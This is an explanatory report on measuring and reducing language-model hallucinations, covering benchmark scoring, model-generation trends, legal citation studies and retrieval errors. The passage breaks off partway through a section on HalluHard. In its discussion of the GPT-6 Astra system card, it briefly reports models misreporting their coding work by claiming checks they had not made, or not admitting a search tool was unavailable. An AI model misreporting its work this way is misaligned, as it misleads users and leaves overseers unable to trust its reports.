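# How Well Developers' Methods Reduce AI Hallucinations and Improve Reliability: The Evidence

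## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as sound but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Well-known examples are the nonexistent court precedents cited in real legal briefs. Developers try to reduce hallucinations by giving models documents to work from, training and prompting them differently, and checking their answers. It is hard to establish how much these methods help, partly because researchers count hallucinations in several incompatible ways.

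A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible token based on the text so far, picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the text. Training on very large amounts of text sets these probabilities, and further training turns the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions. The model learns a good deal of true information in training, since true sentences are often likely ones. But no step in the process checks whether a sentence is true. If the training text held little about a minor painter's date of birth, for example, the model can still produce a day, month and year in the right format, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as a correct one.

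### Factual errors, grounding errors and reliability

A factual error is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of models' knowledge and their ability to recognise its limits, includes a sample question about Loveless v. Diehl, a case the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The 79-acre farm at issue was in Faulkner County, but the sample wrong answer puts it in Polk County.

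A grounding error is a claim that conflicts with, or goes beyond, a document or picture that the user supplied or that the model cites. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to describe a photograph of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen. The model got the letters and their colours right but wrote that the artist's signature, which is black in the photograph, was in white text.

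Factual errors and grounding errors can occur separately. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source contains a factual error but no grounding error. If a summary adds a true fact from the model's memory, that is a grounding error even though the fact is correct, and it matters to someone who only wants to know what a contract says. A method that reduces one kind of error may therefore have no effect on the other.

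Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper that introduces a set of hallucination tests, separates hallucination from factuality, which it describes as a matter of absolute fact. In the narrower sense, which Jackson and colleagues contrast with their own, a hallucination contradicts the model's input or its training data, so a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training is wrong but not hallucinating. This distinction is reasonable in theory but hard for outsiders to apply, because developers seldom publish their training data. The broader sense is more practical for judging what reaches a user.

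Reliability is a broader concept still, meaning how consistently a system does what its developer or user intends across repeated and varied use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts reliability problems into five groups: hallucinations, failures of basic reasoning such as arithmetic errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and failures of coordination between AI systems that work together. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, can be unreliable without stating anything false, for example by sending a user's private image to an outside service. A model that declines every question is also unreliable, although it never hallucinates.

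The boundaries between these groups change. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) classified outdated news and inaccurate medical information as failures of contextual knowledge, but the 2026 edition lists both as hallucinations.

### The methods, and two official verdicts

Methods for reducing hallucinations fall into four families. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents or search results and gives them to the model before it answers. Training methods change the model itself, either by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the trainer scores the model's outputs and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The third family leaves the model unchanged and uses instructions in the prompt or extra reasoning before the answer. Detection and filtering methods check a finished answer for claims that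 are likely to be wrong, then block, flag or correct them.

In January 2025 Bengio acknowledged that researchers had proposed such methods, but found "no robust evidence on the efficacy of these methods" and no method that was fail-proof. This finding covers evidence available by 5 December 2024, when the writing period ended, and does not show that the methods fail. In the same section, Bengio attributed the lack of evidence to techniques for measuring reliability problems, which were not robust enough for anyone to dependably assess the methods.

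Bengio and colleagues were more positive in February 2026. They judged that hallucinations had generally become less likely. They listed retrieval and fine-tuning for factuality among the methods developers can use against them, and wrote that such techniques can reduce failure rates. But they concluded that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains", and gave medicine as one of their main examples.

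These two verdicts are compatible. The earlier one concerns the evidence for the methods themselves, while much of the later one concerns the overall trend. Models can improve without anyone knowing which of several simultaneous changes caused the improvement. Testing either verdict requires some agreement on what to count as a hallucination.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

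Suppose a model is asked 1,000 short factual questions closed-book, meaning it must rely on its training, without search or documents. It can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for instance by writing "I don't know". At first it gets 450 right and 440 wrong and abstains on 110. After an intervention that makes it more cautious, it gets 400 right and 100 wrong and abstains on 500. A third, tiny model gets 20 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 970. The numbers are invented, but the measures are in common use.

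| Measure | Calculation | Before | After | Tiny model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 45% | 40% | 2% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 44% | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate when answering | wrong ÷ questions the model tried to answer | 49.4% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 80% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | +1 | +30 | +1 |

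After the intervention, the model gave 50 fewer right answers and 340 fewer wrong ones, a drop of nearly seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Accuracy therefore fell slightly, while every other measure in the table improved. Reporting only accuracy would make the intervention look like a small loss, while reporting only the hallucination rate would make it look like a very large gain.

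The tiny model has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three, even though it can answer almost none of the questions correctly. When it does answer, it is wrong a third of the time, which is more often than the cautious model. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to them instead of declining. The tiny model scores best because it declines to answer nearly every question.

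In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The model has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading models. It was not in the top three for accuracy, where the leader scored 67%, or for the Omniscience Index. Jackson and colleagues had found that accuracy on the test rises with model size, so a model this small presumably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question. A low rate does not always have this explanation. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the second-lowest rate and the highest index of any model on Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

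The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more, because its denominator includes only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose the first model learns the answers to all 110 questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 560 right and 440 wrong. It makes exactly as many errors as before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 80% to 100% because it no longer abstains on any questions.

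Readers also tend to mistake the hallucination rate for the share of all answers that were false. When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. Those questions made up 61% of the total, so the model gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, which is a poor result on a hard set of questions.

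None of these measures directly captures calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. Jackson and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean a model's ability to abstain at the right moments. The two are connected because a model can hardly choose when to abstain without some sense of how likely it is to be right. But a test that records only "answered" or "abstained" doesn't show whether an answer was given with 55% confidence or 99%.

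### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built the original test from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources. The model under test gets no tools and is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The same model might abstain less without this instruction, so the test partly measures the instruction's effect.

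A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, then assigns one of four grades. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Partially correct answers score zero in the index. The hallucination rate's denominator includes them along with abstentions, so they lower the rate slightly.

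The index gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, gives none for abstaining, and scales the average to run from −100 to 100. If a model's chance of being right is q, answering earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, points on average, so it raises the expected score only when q is above one half. Under plain accuracy, answering earns q on average, which is never below zero, so guessing whenever unsure maximizes the expected score. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason models trained and compared on accuracy keep guessing.

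The rule has a weakness, which its designers acknowledge. A model that refused all 6,000 questions would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in November 2025. Even the model that attempted the fewest questions tried 42% of them. The tiny model in the table shows the same problem, since it ties with the first model at +1 although one of them answers more than twenty times as many questions correctly as the other.

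Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. In the worked example, this gives +23 before the intervention, +35 after it and +1.5 for the tiny model, which seems a more sensible ranking. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above one third. But the right penalty depends on the use. Someone who wants answers only from a model that is at least 90% sure should deduct nine points for each error, which gives the three models scores of −351, −50 and −7. All three do worse than a model that refuses everything. An intervention can therefore look like a clear success at one penalty and still leave a model that is not worth consulting at another. This may explain the gap between the general improvement that Bengio and colleagues describe and the standard they set for critical domains.

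Artificial Analysis has since changed how it uses the results. Its November 2026 *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the test now has 3,000 questions. The company's overall Intelligence Index scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, for up to 10 points and 5 points. If both enter as plain percentages, the model before the intervention would score 5.5 out of 15, the model after it 8.2, and the tiny model 5.1. A model that declines to answer would still get nearly all of the 5 points for not hallucinating.

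### Short questions

Most closed-book tests follow the pattern of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from November 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, uses short questions with a single indisputable answer because they are quick to grade, whereas a long answer can contain dozens of factual claims that are each hard to check. The paper acknowledges that improvement on short questions may not carry over to long answers.

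In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition in the original SimpleQA questions, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and kept SimpleQA's main score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A harmonic mean stays low when either part is low, so a model cannot do well by guessing at everything or by hardly ever answering. In the worked example, F1 is 47.6 before the intervention, 53.3 after it and 3.9 for the tiny model. Unlike the hallucination rate and the index, F1 puts the tiny model last by a wide margin.

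Two models in the September 2025 results show how much abstention matters. GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%, but each got about 46% of its attempted answers wrong. GPT-5 had the better F1 score, 52.3 against 28.3. Claude Opus 4 had a much lower hallucination rate when calculated from the same answers using AA-Omniscience's definition, about 20% against 89%. Which model hallucinated less depends on whether the user would rather have a doubtful answer or none.

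The questions in such tests are hard on purpose. Haas and colleagues discarded questions that all the leading models in their filter answered correctly. For their own closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five strong open-weight models (models anyone can download) had all got wrong. An error rate of 40% on such a set is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets an error, but it is useful for comparing models, or one model before and after a change. These tests also measure only what models can recall from memory. Haas and colleagues report that models with search switched on answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly.

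Scores also depend on how closely an answer must match the reference. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The original grading marked 8,333 as wrong, but Haas and colleagues accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which makes it correct. In AA-Omniscience, by contrast, giving a software version as "1.5" counts as an error when the reference is "1.5.0".

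### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer, such as a biography or an explanation, can be mostly right, so claim-level tests split it into separate statements and check each one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes three of these tests. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a text into atomic facts, which are statements containing one piece of information each. SAFE, from 2024, extended the approach beyond biographies. It extracts claims, rewrites those with vague references (such as "he" or "the company") so that they make sense alone, and then drops those rated irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's designers, also in 2024, objected that this last step discards many claims that could have been verified. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences for context, so the claims don't need to be rewritten.

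The same text can get different scores depending on which claims are counted. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, of which two are false and eight are opinions or generalities that nobody could check. The error rate is 10% (2 of 20) if those eight count as acceptable, but nearly 17% (2 of 12) if they are excluded.

Error rates also look much lower when measured per claim than per answer. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one falsehood. According to Aigazine, a secondary source, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that about 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. A developer can accurately quote either figure, but the per-response figure is closer to what a reader needs if they will act on the answer without checking every line.

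### Answers against a document, and the FACTS suite

Grounding tests give the model a source and check whether its answer stays within it. FACTS Grounding is part of the suite that Cheng and colleagues at Google published in December 2025. The model receives a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as law, medicine or finance, and an instruction to use only that document. Two model judges then look for claims that the document does not support. One such claim fails the entire response, so an answer with 29 supported claims and one unsupported claim fails, although its error rate on a claim-level test would be 3.3%.

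A response can score well under such a strict rule by saying very little, so the judges also decide whether it addresses the request. If it doesn't, they mark it as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company faced challenges.

The suite's other three parts are closed-book questions, questions that call for web search, and questions about images. Its headline score averages all four parts, which hides large differences between models. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost the same overall, at 52.0 and 51.3.

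| Share of responses counted as accurate, December 2025 | o3 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| With search | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Against a supplied document | 36.2% | 62.1% |
| About an image | 39.9% | 39.2% |

A user who wanted trivia answered from memory would have done better with o3, and one who wanted contracts summarised would have done better with Claude, so no single "hallucination rate" could have guided both. "Accurate" also means something different in each row. An answer from memory is accurate if it gets one fact right, while a response based on a document is accurate only if the document supports every claim in it.

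### Why the percentages do not line up

GPT-5's results show why hallucination rates from different benchmarks shouldn't be compared directly. Soon after the model's release in August 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported that it had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara. A few months later, its rate on AA-Omniscience was 81% at the high reasoning setting. The gap reflects differences between the benchmarks rather than a decline in the model. Vectara's rate is the share of summaries that stray from the document the model was given. AA-Omniscience's rate is the share of wrong answers among the hard closed-book questions that the model failed to get right.

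Results reported under the same test name may not be comparable. Cheng and colleagues score FACTS Grounding with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, whereas an earlier version of the test used three older models. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a different model, reports FACTS Grounding results from a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counts a response as addressing the request if any one of the three approves. Judges differ in strictness, so they may account for part of any gap between that report's score and one on the official leaderboard.

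Questions also change. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. A before-and-after comparison is therefore informative only when the questions, prompt, tools and judges stay the same and the result includes the number of abstentions and errors.

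## How much less do current models hallucinate than earlier ones?

On most tests that researchers have repeated across model generations, current models hallucinate much less often than models from 2023. The improvement varies by subject and model, and several new models did worse than the ones they replaced. The most informative comparisons give old and new models the same prompts.

### Fifty findings rerun on newer models

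In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings cover reasoning, bias, flattery and many other topics as well as hallucination, so the totals mostly show how fast knowledge about models goes out of date.

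For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the size of the effect across model release dates and took the line's value for 30 September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if that value was one fifth or less of the effect in the original paper. They classed 22 of the 50 findings (44%) as expired, 17 (34%) as weakened, 8 (16%) as persisting and 3 (6%) as stronger.

The finding that models fabricate citations has expired, but the findings that they invent software package names and hallucinate in niche domains have only weakened. Someone who asks about an obscure subject can therefore expect less improvement than the citation result suggests.

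That result comes from repeating an older experiment. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) puts the leading models' fabrication rate at or near zero.

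This is strong evidence that one notorious failure has become rare, but "expired" is a loose category. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the cutoff is one fifth of 55%, or 11%, so the finding would count as expired even if the trend line was still at one fake citation in ten. Queen and Zou also point out that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some individual models. The experiment checks only whether a cited work exists, so it would not catch a literature review that misdescribes real papers.

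Models acting as judges favour their own answers more than the original study found. This matters because developers and testing companies rely on model judges for many hallucination tests. The risk of this bias is smaller when the judge only compares a short answer with a reference than when it rates an answer's quality.

According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, the effects that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication. Academic publishing struggles to keep up. Turner gives the example of a PLOS One paper from April 2026 that compared doctoral students with generative AI in general, but took all its AI answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Studies of methods against hallucination can go out of date in the same way. A technique that removed half of GPT-3.5's fake citations may have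 little left to remove in a model that seldom produces any.

### Invented legal citations

Results from legal work are less encouraging. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of the models OpenAI offers to free ChatGPT users. They gave each model the same roughly 100 legal drafting prompts, collected more than 8,000 citations and checked them against CourtListener and Westlaw, two databases of court decisions.

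The early GPT-4o models hallucinated much less than the GPT-3.5 models, but the improvement did not continue. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, which Liu and colleagues call a statistically significant regression (p = 0.001; chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 1,000 times). They conclude that hallucination rates for legal work are probably not improving in free and low-cost models.

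At an error rate of 6.57% per citation, a draft with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one bad citation, or somewhat less if errors cluster in the harder documents. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models include more citations per document and draw them from a wider, less familiar set of cases, so a lawyer or clerk has more to check, and each check can take longer, even if the error rate stays the same.

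The two studies appear to disagree, but they measured different things:

- **Starting point.** Both found a large improvement on GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues' regression is a step back from later models. GPT-5.1's 6.57% would even fall inside the range that Queen and Zou's rule treats as expired for literature reviews, which is about 11% or less.
- **Date.** GPT-5.1 was ten months old by the time the newest models in Queen and Zou's panel came out.
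- **Tier.** Liu and colleagues tested only free models, whereas Queen and Zou's panel ranges from small models to the developers' best.
- **Subject and prompt.** A short literature review leaves the model free to pick well-known works. A legal draft needs authority for a particular point, and the citation has to be exact. Liu and colleagues found a brief from before the AI era whose writers had typed volume 216 of a law report instead of 276, and one wrong digit like that sends the reader to the wrong place.

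These two studies don't show how much each difference contributes. Testing current models, both free and paid, on the legal prompts would do much to answer that. Until then, the safest reading is that a paying user of a leading model in late 2026 will seldom get an invented academic reference, but that this may not hold for a free model asked to draft a legal brief. Many people use free models. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, made this point when he attributed the rise in fabricated references in published papers to the wider use of language models, including older ones. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

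### Hard questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, gives a more continuous record. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By about September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the original version with 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In early November 2026, it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

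The index alone doesn't show how a model improved, but the index and one other published figure are enough to calculate the remaining measures. Figures marked "≈" below were calculated this way and may be off by a point or more because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Test version | Index | Accuracy | Wrong ÷ all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), Nov 2025 | Original | ≈ −10 | 39% | ≈ 49% | 81% |
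| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), Sept 2026 | Original | 43 | 67% | ≈ 24% | ≈ 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), Nov 2026 | Revised | 46 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), Nov 2026 | Revised | 54 | ≈ 59% | ≈ 5% | 11% |

On the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 had ten months earlier, mainly because it answered more of them correctly. Its hallucination rate was only slightly lower, because it still guessed at most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

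Gemini 4 Carbon reached a higher index by usually declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. It gave fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but less than a quarter as many wrong ones. Excluding declined questions, about 7% of Carbon's answers on the revised test were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable's. Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on an answer without checking it. Fable may suit someone who checks everything, because it gives more right answers.

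Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three on the index, so its accuracy was at most about 48%, which would still be respectable on hard questions.

Developers' rankings on these measures have also changed. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led the index because of its low hallucination rate, while the scores of the leading OpenAI and xAI models depended more on accuracy. A year later Anthropic had the highest accuracy and Google had the two lowest hallucination rates. A developer's reputation for caution or knowledge may therefore last no more than one or two generations of models.

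Leaked answers explain little or none of the rise in scores. The test has been public for a year, so models could have learned its answers in training, but Artificial Analysis publishes only part of the question set. In October 2026 it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. On average, the models scored 0.2 points higher on the private ones.

### The setbacks of 2025

Despite the rise in these scores, some newer models have hallucinated more than older ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Both did worse than the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of questions about people. TechRider's *Halucinațiile AI devin din ce în ce mai grave*, a Romanian account of New Scientist's reporting, gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3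 and 48% for o4-mini.

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* notes that o4-mini is smaller and cheaper than o3, so a weaker result was to be expected. A smaller model stores less knowledge about people. But size does not explain why o3, which OpenAI presented as an advance on o1, hallucinated about twice as often as o1. OpenAI wrote at the time that more research was needed to understand the cause. A spokesperson said that hallucinations were not inherently more common in reasoning models and that the company was working to reduce the rates for o3 and o4-mini.

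A study published the same month found a similar setback in grounding. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Uwe Peters of the University of Bonn and his team examined 4,900 summaries of research papers by ten models. Newer models overstated the findings more than older ones did. In one case, DeepSeek turned a statement that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" into a recommendation of a safe and effective treatment. Such an error is easy to miss because the source is real and the summary is close to it. All ten models are now old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a generation of models can become more capable in general but less faithful to a text.

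### OpenAI's figures, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Developers can measure how often their models make errors in real conversations, which outsiders can't do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published such an estimate for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. The figures below are from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Each pair is an older model and the successor OpenAI lists for it in the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model.

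| Model | Incorrect claims ÷ all claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim ÷ all responses | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (successor to o3) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (successor to GPT-4o) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The reasoning model improved far more than the ordinary one. The share of responses with a major error fell by 78% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and by 44% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. More than one in nine gpt-5-main responses still had a major error.

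The last column is evidence that the newer models didn't make fewer errors simply by saying less. Both GPT-5 models gave slightly fewer correct claims per response, but this loss is small compared with the drop in errors. The percentages imply that incorrect claims per response fell from about 1.1 with o3 to about 0.3 with gpt-5-thinking, while correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. The setback with o3 had therefore ended within four months, at least on this measure, although PersonQA and the traffic estimate are different tests.

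OpenAI's next figures show another setback, this time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Aigazine reports from the GPT-5.2 system card that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40 percent, which is about right for major errors measured from GPT-5.1, but the drop from GPT-5 is only 21%. GPT-5.1 also did badly on Liu and colleagues' legal prompts. They tested a free version and OpenAI tested the Thinking version, so this is weak corroboration, but it makes it less likely that the legal result was a quirk of the prompts.

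These percentages can't be combined with the earlier ones into a single trend, such as a fall in incorrect claims from o3's 12.7% to GPT-5.2's 0.8%. For GPT-5's thinking model, the share of incorrect claims is 4.5% in the first set of figures and 1.1% in the second, but the share of responses with major errors is 4.8% in the first and 7.3% in the second. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or both. Hallucination rates also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. On HalluHard, a test of difficult multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% without web search, down from 71.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

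Most of the available figures for 2026 are relative. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of published claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default model in ChatGPT, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Halving the number of errors is a substantial gain, but a reader can't tell from these figures whether one claim in five or one in a hundred is still wrong. It is also unclear whether the answers became shorter, which would reduce the number of false claims without making each claim more reliable.

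OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. OpenAI measured whether the new model made any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and the gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use.

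This way of choosing conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester collects only the questions that the old model got wrong, the old model fails all of them and the new one fails about 10%, although neither is better overall. The bias in OpenAI's comparison is probably much milder, because the flagged conversations came from users of several earlier models and a model doesn't give the same answer every time. OpenAI acknowledges the same effect elsewhere in the card, saying that older models' low scores on a set of adversarial prompts are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

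Two other tests in the card measure whether a model accurately reports its own work to the user. In one, the task calls for a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't admit this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning effort. In the other, Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming checks it had not made. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the ratio is more informative than either model's rate. Both results suggest that the improvement extends beyond factual knowledge to admitting when something could not be done.

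OpenAI's August 2025 figures are its most useful for an ordinary user, because they come from real traffic and give error rates rather than reductions. But they are more than a year old. If OpenAI published the same estimate for each new model, graded the same way, outsiders could judge progress much better than they can from any of the later comparisons.

### Why the trend does not identify the cause

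None of these comparisons shows which of a new model's many changes lowered its error rate. OpenAI describes alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra that range from the data mix in the first stage of training to the grading of outputs in reinforcement learning, but it does not report how much each one affected factual accuracy.

Some results at least narrow down what changed between models. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, while its predecessor o4-mini abstained on 1%. The newer model could therefore be wrong on at most 48% of the questions, however little it knew. The figures don't show whether OpenAI achieved this large increase in abstention by rewarding abstention, penalising wrong answers or changing training in some other way. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1's advantage over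 GPT-5 looks like a gain in knowledge, which could come from a larger model or better training data as easily as from any method aimed at hallucination.

Even a model's developers can learn little from a trend about what caused it. OpenAI knew every change it had made between o1 and o3 but could not immediately explain why the hallucination rate had doubled. Finding the cause requires an ablation, in which researchers add or remove one component and keep everything else the same. Web search is one of the easier components to test this way because testers can turn it on and off without retraining the model.

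## How much does access to search or documents help?

Search helps most with short questions whose answers are easy to find online. Without search, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. With web search, GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of the original set's reference answers are thought to be faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. The two results come from different question sets and model settings, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

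Longer answers with citations improve less. The model has to find the right documents, read them properly and match each statement to a source, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### How retrieval works, and where errors enter

Most retrieval systems follow roughly the same six steps, whether they search the web or a company's own files.

1. **Query.** The model, or a program around it, turns the user's question into search terms. An ambiguous question can send the search in the wrong direction. A question about parking rules in Cambridge, for instance, might bring back pages about Massachusetts when the user lives in England.
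2. **Search.** A search engine compares the query with a collection of documents. It may match words, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The right document may be missing from the collection, or the collection may hold only an outdated version.
3. **Ranking.** The system sorts the results and keeps the top few. A useful passage can fall just below the cutoff, behind pages that share the question's vocabulary but don't answer it.
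4. **Insertion.** The system cuts the chosen documents into passages and adds them to the prompt. A cut can separate a rule from its exception.
5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply from the passages. It can misread them, fill a gap from memory, or decline to answer although the answer is there.
6. **Citation.** The model attaches sources to its statements. A source can be real and on the right topic without supporting the sentence it is attached to.

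These errors add up. If each of the six steps independently worked 95% of the time, all six would work only about 74% of the time.

Several of these errors look like ordinary hallucinations to the user. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems that search repeatedly, lists three situations in which models hallucinate despite retrieval: the passages are on topic but don't contain enough facts, the documents contradict each other, or the model fails to use material in the middle of a long prompt. Repeated searching can also carry a false statement from one round into the material for the next.

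*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of the first situation. A user asks how much Green Fields Co. raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but doesn't mention fundraising, so the model should say that it can't answer the question. Instead, it replies that the company raised no funds that month.

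A developer can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether retrieval or the model failed. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes how to find out by saving the retrieved passages and checking whether they contained the answer. If they did, the model failed to use them; otherwise, retrieval failed. In pilot runs on one commercial product, a third of the failures were abstentions on questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, so a better search engine would not have fixed them.

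### HalluHard's comparison with and without web search

Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, is one of the more demanding tests of how much search helps. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half well known (more than 1,000). The medical questions come from published clinical guidelines.

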